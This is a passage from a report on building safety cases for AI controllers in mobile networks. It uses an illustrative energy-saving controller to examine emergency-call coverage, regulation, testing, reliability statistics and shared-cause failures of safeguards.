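The Parliament of Australia's *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Triple Zero Custodian and Emergency Calling Powers) Act 2025* (2025) now lets ACMA demand information about how operators run, maintain and test software that relates to emergency calls, without waiting for something to go wrong. ACMA can also order operators to take steps to develop policies and procedures. It could use these powers to obtain the energy controller's test results, and perhaps much of what a safety case would contain. A government official,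 the Triple Zero Custodian, can require ACMA to issue such an order, normally within seven days.

Another new rule requires operators to keep remote access to their network management tools, with enough redundancy to use them if the core fails, according to Critical Comms' *ACMA approves new rules to strengthen Triple Zero*. The rule addresses a problem that Rogers had in Canada. An operator could use a successful drill under this rule as evidence that its engineers can still stop a controller during a core failure.

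Rules meant to protect callers can have side effects. In 2024, ACMA required operators to block phones that couldn't reach Triple Zero. Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero* reports that some of these phones could be fixed, and that others might have failed only because of temporary network problems. ACMA has since revised the rules.

### What a certificate can prove

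Under the AI Act, a system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This would save providers a lot of work, but most of the standards don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

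Certificates and outside tests can support parts of a safety case:

| Certificate or test | Good evidence that | Weak evidence that |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-management standard | The supplier develops and changes its AI in a controlled way | The controller switches off the right carriers |
| Compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | The product meets cybersecurity requirements | The controller is safe when nobody attacks it |
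| O-RAN interface test | Products from different suppliers can exchange messages | Their decisions are compatible |
| TM Forum validation | Software does the work without staff | Nobody loses access to emergency calls |
| Australia's laboratory tests of phones | The tested phones can switch networks in the tested conditions | The village has another network within range |

The amendment gives one of these legal force. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act automatically meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust, which matters more if the main danger is a bad decision by an uncompromised controller.

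A certificate is most useful for properties that stay the same across networks, such as message formats or how a supplier manages its software. Whether a carrier is a village's only coverage depends on the place, so the operator has to supply that evidence itself.

### Should regulators require safety cases?

Supporters such as Habli and colleagues argue that companies know their own technology best, the same reasoning that persuaded regulators in other industries. A written argument also gives a regulator something specific to challenge. Suppose Optus had been required to claim in advance that it would detect failed emergency calls within 15 minutes, and to explain how. A reviewer who saw that it monitored national totals could have asked whether a failure in one state would show up in them. With an outage report, a regulator can ask that question only after callers have failed to get through.

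Critics doubt that companies would write such arguments honestly, or that anyone would read them closely. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could be dangerous. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, but he recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. He proposed shorter "risk cases", written in-house.

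Cost is another objection. In the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council conclude that complying with the Act is more burdensome than expected, partly because the standards were late. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems and let smaller companies use simpler documentation. Their conclusion was about the AI Act, but a safety case covering every controller on a national network could cost even more than complying with the Act.

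Safety cases could also delay repairs. If a supplier updated a controller every month and the regulator took six weeks to approve each version, approvals would fall further behind with each update. Some of the delayed updates would fix faults, and Telstra's outage showed what can happen when an operator doesn't install an update. A regulator could instead approve limits on how the controller may change, and let operators make urgent repairs before justifying them.

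The regulator would also need staff who can find weak points in a safety argument. In September 2026, an Australian Senate inquiry into Triple Zero failures harshly criticised ACMA, and the inquiry's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, called the regulator "more of a lap dog than a watchdog", according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. The committee recommended mandatory network reliability standards and substantial civil penalties. Such standards are easier to enforce than a duty to make a sound safety argument, but they work best for failures common enough to measure. A controller could meet a reliability target for years before a rare combination of conditions cut off a whole district.

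The best compromise is probably to require a short safety case only for controllers that could remove someone's last way of reaching the emergency services. Operators would not have to justify every minor optimiser, and regulators would have fewer arguments to examine. For the energy controller, the regulator could start by asking how the operator knows which carriers provide the only coverage in an area, and when it last checked.

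## What would a complete safety case contain, and where would it be weakest?

A safety case for the energy controller has to cover the operator's intent, the software that acts on it, the other controllers and the engineers. The example below is an illustration, with an invented operator and invented figures for its network. Its structure comes from three published methods:

- Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe eight stages for arguing that an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot, is safe.
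- Habli and colleagues put SACE inside a broader structure, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It adds ethical questions about the whole system and separate arguments about the AI models within it.
- Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, based on a review of 112 studies.

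### The setting

Hawkins and colleagues start with an "operational domain model", which describes the conditions in which the developers can show that the system is safe. The model needs enough detail for developers to spot hazards. For example, if the model for an office robot lists walls but not their material, nobody may notice that the robot's laser sensor can't detect translucent walls. For the energy controller, a list of carriers wouldn't be detailed enough, because the operator also needs to know who would still have a signal when each carrier is off.

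The operator therefore chooses "anchor" carriers that always stay on and together cover every inhabited place. The controller may switch off only carriers that add capacity.

| Part of the setting | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Area | The northern district, with 100 sites, 400 carriers and 10,000 phones at night |
| Hours | 1:00 to 5:00 |
| Permitted actions | Switch 200 listed carriers off or on, and nothing else |
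| Frequencies | The 200 carriers use bands that no anchor uses |
| Excluded sites | Those serving the hospital, the ambulance station or a village with only one carrier |
| Load | Below 40 per cent on the carriers that stay on, with data no more than five minutes old |
| Excluded conditions | Storm warnings, large events, and faults in the core or transport network |
| Time limit | Every switch-off expires after 30 minutes unless the controller renews it |

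Suppliers already sell similar designs. Rimedo Labs' product brochure, *Cell ONOFF Switching rApp*, describes software that moves phones off a capacity cell before shutting it down and protects the coverage layer. The company promises "Zero Service Impact". A safety case would need evidence for this claim, because moving a phone works only if another carrier can reach it.

The operator also has to decide how safe is safe enough, which SACE leaves to others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who sign off on a risk are often not the ones exposed to it. In this case, people in the farmhouse at the edge of coverage bear the risk so that the operator can save electricity. The ethical part of the BIG argument is meant to rule out arrangements in which some people bear risk without any benefit.

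AI measures save a modest 5 to 15 per cent of energy in live deployments, according to GSMA's *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026). If the controller saves 800 kilowatt-hours a night by switching off 200 carriers, each carrier contributes about 4 kilowatt-hours. Leaving the farmhouse's carrier on would reduce the saving by only 0.5 per cent, so it's hard to justify any extra risk there.

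The top claim is that the controller saves energy as the operator intended, and that nobody loses their last route to the emergency services because of it. Lee and colleagues also offer a template for a weaker claim, that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. In their example, an AI system replaces one of two people who review government tenders. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8 per cent with the AI and 3.0 per cent without it. The limit was 5 per cent, two-thirds above the human baseline, which may be acceptable for tenders but not for emergency calls.

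### The claims and their strongest defeaters

Hawkins and colleagues divide the top claim into two parts, that the system is safe in the permitted conditions and that it stays safe if it leaves them. For the energy controller, seven more specific claims support both parts.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Best available kind | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intent protects everyone who needs it | A list of places and the carriers that reach them | Signal measurements and test calls at each place | Someone needs help in a place that isn't on the list |
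| The software receives the intent that the operator approved | A comparison of the approved and active versions | A fixed form and an automatic comparison | The approved list names the wrong carrier |
| Every switch-off passes a check | Proof that forbidden commands fail | An attempt to switch off every carrier | Commands can reach a base station by another route |
| Other controllers can't make an approved action unsafe | A list of everything that can change an anchor | A lock on the anchors, tested from every controller | Someone adds a controller that bypasses the lock |
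| Limits hold while the controller runs | Results with late, missing and false data | Deliberate faults on real equipment | Traffic rises faster than carriers can restart |
| Engineers can recover the network | Recovery times in realistic conditions | Unannounced night drills with the core disconnected | Nobody notices the failure for hours |
| The case stays up to date | A link from each result to the versions tested | Automatic blocking of untested versions | The change happens outside the operator's systems |

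The case is weakest on whether the intent is complete and on other controllers. In both areas, the operator has to show that it hasn't overlooked anything, but tests can only cover what somebody thought to test. SACE deals with such gaps by marking points in the argument that need separate justification. For instance, the list of inhabited places would need a justification explaining who compiled it, which records they used, and how they looked for omissions.

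### Testing coverage once for every combination

The 200 carriers can be on or off in about 10⁶⁰ combinations, far too many to test, but the operator can test the worst one, in which all 200 are off. The anchors use separate frequency bands, so switching on another carrier shouldn't weaken an anchor's signal. Any place that has a signal in that test should therefore have one in every other combination.

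To test this, the operator could switch off all the permitted carriers around one group of sites at a time, measure the signal at every inhabited place, and make test calls. Crews should be ready to restore the carriers at once, because the test could leave someone without service. The results would be much stronger evidence than a forecast from a digital twin, and they wouldn't depend on how the controller makes decisions.

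The test still has gaps. A survey van measures the signal on the road, but the signal may be weaker inside the farmhouse if its walls are thick. The list covers only places where people live, so it could omit a forest road where a driver crashes at 3:00. The operator could add roads and indoor measurements, but it would still have to decide when the list was complete.

The test also does not measure capacity. If hundreds of drivers leave a closed motorway, the anchors may reach every phone but be too busy to serve them all. The safety case relies on the load limit to ensure enough capacity.

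### Translation and checking

The owner can specify the energy controller's intent in a form with an area, hours, targets and a list of permitted carriers, so the controller doesn't need a language model to interpret it. Before each night's run, software compares the active form with the approved one, field by field. This would catch tampering and many accidental changes, but not an error in the approved list of carriers, perhaps because someone had renumbered a site.

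A gate between the controller and the base stations blocks any command that the setting doesn't permit. Lee and colleagues call this kind of claim "actuation-limited", because safety depends on what the system cannot do. Engineers can test the list by trying to switch off each of the 400 carriers. The gate should allow 200 commands and block 200. They should repeat the test outside the permitted hours, when the gate should block all 400.

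Certification could supply some of the remaining evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* proposes three levels for learned controllers in O-RAN networks:

- Interface tests show that the controller communicates correctly.
- Integration tests show that it works with a stated range of equipment and that the operator can update or remove it safely.
- "Intelligence assurance" tests the decisions themselves, including with delayed data, unusual traffic and other xApps running.

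Better training can also reduce how often the gate must intervene. Habli and colleagues describe a model for recommending drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that recommended a dangerous sudden change of dose in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians. After the researchers penalised such changes in training and altered the model's inputs, the rate fell to 8 per cent. An operator could similarly penalise attempts to switch off an anchor, but the gate would still be essential if 8 per cent of decisions remained dangerous.

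### Finding dangerous decisions

Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario in three parts: what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings, and its decision. For example, the controller is saving energy at 3:00, the farmhouse depends on one carrier, and the controller decides to switch that carrier off. Engineers then compare the real situation with what the system's data indicate:

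| Does the farmhouse depend on the carrier? | Do the data show this? | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Switch off | The farmhouse loses its signal |
| Yes | No | Switch off | The farmhouse loses its signal |
| Yes | No | Leave on | The farmhouse is safe by luck |
| No | Yes | Leave on | The controller wastes some electricity |

The failures in the two dangerous rows have the same result but need different remedies. The gate can stop a bad choice that the controller makes from correct data. But if the data are wrong, a gate that uses the same data will approve the mistake, so the operator needs an independent measurement.

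SACE also adapts HAZOP, a method in which engineers apply prompt words to each part of a design to find possible failures. The prompt "erroneous but credible" is useful for the coverage map, because an entry that wrongly shows a second carrier looks exactly like a correct one. The prompt "intermittent" could lead engineers to ask what happens if load data keep disappearing and returning.

### Other controllers

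The anchors protect people only while their settings stay the same. Belter and Głąbowski describe a network in which separate controllers manage energy, capacity and service quality, and each may see only the information relevant to its own goal. If the service-quality controller lowers an anchor's power to reduce interference in town, the farmhouse can lose its signal even though the energy controller has switched off only permitted carriers.

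A lock on each anchor's power, antenna tilt and frequency would prevent this. Engineers could test the lock by trying to change those settings from every controller and staff account. However, a technician at the site might bypass it. An anchor can also break down, in which case the controller should turn on every carrier nearby.

Little outside guidance supports this part of the case. Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on individual systems and leave out the additional risks when several work together. NGMN's *GFN Energy Efficiency Roadmap* recommends that standards organisations define ways to coordinate radio units whose energy-saving mechanisms may compete. The operator would therefore have to rely mainly on its own tests of this set of controllers.

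### Leaving the permitted conditions

The case also has to explain how the controller recognises that conditions are no longer permitted. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that can't directly measure whether rainfall has reached its limit. The car instead detects when the wipers switch to their fast setting, which happens below the limit and so gives an early warning. The energy controller has no sensor for a "large event", but the weekly comparison of connected phones could give a similar warning. False alarms would waste only a little electricity.

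In SACE, a "minimum risk strategy" sets out what the system does outside its permitted conditions. For the energy controller, it would usually mean turning on every carrier, although a core failure needs a different response. A "reduced operating domain" covers less serious problems. If load data are more than five minutes old, for example, the controller might be allowed to switch carriers on but not off.

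Neither response should depend on an engineer taking over quickly. According to Hawkins and colleagues, a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking control of an autonomous car. An engineer who hasn't been following the controller's work would probably take much longer to understand the state of 100 sites. An engineer might also misread a safe action and override it with a dangerous one, so drills should include cases where the right decision is to leave the controller alone.

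### What a million clean actions would prove

The 90-night trial, with its 18,000 clean actions, could rule out only failure rates worse than about 1 in 6,000. For any number *n* of independent clean actions, the same method gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After a million actions without a failure, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 3 in a million, or about 30 failures in the next ten million actions. A single failure in the first million would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The operator would then need about 1.6 million actions in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 3 in a million.

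Even this calculation is too generous if the actions aren't independent. One error in the load data could spoil every decision on the same night. In the worst case, each night counts as only one trial, however many actions it contains:

| Source of the million clean actions | Nights | Rate of bad nights that the record still allows |
|---|---|---|
| One district, with 200 actions a night | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
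| Fifty districts, with 10,000 actions a night | 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 200,000 sites, with one action each a night | 5 | 45 in 100 |

The last row is about the size of a real project. GSMA's *Bharti Airtel*, a case study of the Indian operator, describes AI energy saving aimed at around 200,000 sites. A project that large could reach a million actions within a week, but those actions would cover only one week's weather and traffic. In the fifty-district example, the next ten million actions could include about 30 bad nights, each with up to 10,000 failures.

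Research on software reliability supports this caution. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a record with no failures can give less confidence than one with a few. An unbroken run of successes may be a sign that the tests are repeating one another and so add little evidence.

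The record is also weaker evidence when conditions change. If only 1,000 of the million actions took place in unusual traffic, the bound for those conditions is 3/1,000, so a single night of unusual traffic with 10,000 actions could include 30 failures. Undetected failures also raise the bound, which doubles to 6/*n* if the operator notices only half of all serious failures.

A good record therefore supports the safety case but isn't enough on its own. The coverage test and the gate protect better against rare failures, because neither depends on the controller's past behaviour.

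### Why safeguards fail together

A digital twin and a rule checker that share a faulty map can miss the same dangerous plans, and adding more safeguards may not help much. If four safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans, multiplying the rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a dangerous plan gets past all of them. Lee and colleagues' templates include this kind of reasoning as a "barrier argument", but it requires the safeguards to be independent.

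Suppose a fraction *β* of each safeguard's misses comes from a shared cause that defeats all of them, such as an error in the coverage map. If each safeguard misses a fraction *m* of dangerous plans, the fraction that gets past *k* safeguards is roughly

*βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)ᵏ

With *m* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.1, two safeguards let through about 1.8 per cent of dangerous plans. Four let through about 1 per cent, which is 100 times the rate found by multiplying their individual miss rates. Adding more safeguards that use the same map can't bring the rate below 1 per cent.

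The operator should therefore list what each safeguard depends on. In this illustration, the list might look like this:

| Safeguard | Coverage map | Central load data | Management network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from a digital twin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer who reviews that forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Load monitor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gate with a list based on measurements | No | No | No |
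| Timer in each base station | No | No | No |
| Test phone in the village | No | No | No |

The engineer's review relies on the same two data sources as the twin, so it adds little protection. The test phone is cheap and doesn't depend on any of the three shared sources. If its regular calls stop arriving, the operator knows something is wrong, even if every counter looks normal.

A table like this can omit less obvious connections. The timers at all 100 sites may run the same software, so one bug could disable them together. Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical backups share the same weaknesses. They suggest using different development teams or different specifications, but note that real diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. They also say a monitor should be independent of the system it checks, but allow it to use the same inputs, so bad data could affect both the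 energy controller and its monitor.

### Keeping the case current

SACE covers the work done before a system enters service, so the operator needs another method once the system is running. Lee and colleagues provide a template whose top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: a controlled process for making and reversing the update, a comparison with the old version, live measurements within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the change. At most 10 per cent of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring during operation, so the operator has few examples to follow.

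Different changes affect different parts of the case:

- A retrained model starts its record of clean actions again from zero, but the coverage test remains valid.
- A new house or a rebuilt road means new signal measurements.
- A replaced or adjusted anchor means repeating the coverage test nearby.
- A new controller means testing the lock on the anchors again.
- New base-station software means testing the timers and restart times again.

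The first item is an advantage of this design. Operators could retrain the controller fairly often without repeating the most expensive field measurements, because those measurements do not depend on the model's choices.

Software can enforce some of these links. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching a machine-readable record to each version of a model or dataset. The record lists the property tested, the method, the result, the conditions and a digital fingerprint of the version. If a required result is missing or too low, the system blocks deployment. Zhao demonstrated a prototype on one application, a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents.

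Such a system could stop the operator from deploying a retrained model on the basis of its predecessor's test results. It would be less reliable for combinations of controllers. Zhao suggests, for example, that two models that vote on an answer could be given the lower of their two robustness scores. That may be cautious enough for voting, but two controllers with high individual scores can still interfere with each other. The system also wouldn't detect that a family had moved into an empty cottage, so somebody has to check the list of places regularly.

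### A case for a network-wide agent

Much of this argument works because the controller can do so little. The operator might also want an agent that can diagnose faults, change routes, adjust antennas and update software anywhere in the network.

| | Energy controller | Network-wide agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Switching 200 listed carriers | Any command its tools accept |
| Worst permitted state | All 200 off, which the operator can test | Unknown, because the actions combine in too many ways |
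| Instructions | A form with a few fields | Free text |
| Fallback | Usually every carrier on | Different for each kind of action |
| Past record | Many similar actions | Relatively few actions of each kind |
| Model updates | When the operator chooses | Possibly when an outside supplier chooses |

A good record would reveal even less about the agent. If the agent completed a million actions without a failure, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, it would have done each kind only 1,000 times. The failure rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 1 in 333, even if all the actions were independent.

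The BIG argument treats the two systems' models differently. The energy controller has a purpose-specific model, so the operator can trace a danger such as lost coverage to its training data and tests. The agent uses a general-purpose model, whose developer didn't design it for this network. Habli and colleagues describe safety arguments for such models as early-stage and lacking independent scrutiny. Even a sound argument that the model won't help with cyberattacks, for example, wouldn't show that it can identify which carrier serves the farmhouse.

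The operator could make the agent easier to justify by putting checks in the software that carries out the agent's commands. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes such a design and evaluates it on a radio simulator. Alternatively, the agent could act only through bounded controllers, each with its own gate and safety case. Lee and colleagues call this a "tool-use limited" claim.

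But permitted actions can still be dangerous in combination. The agent might use one tool to move traffic onto an anchor and another to restart the neighbouring site for a software update. Each tool's gate could approve its own command, but together the commands could overload the anchor, which could then fail to connect an emergency call. The safety case would also need limits that apply across all the agent's tools, such as a minimum spare capacity on every anchor, and evidence that none of the tools can bypass them.
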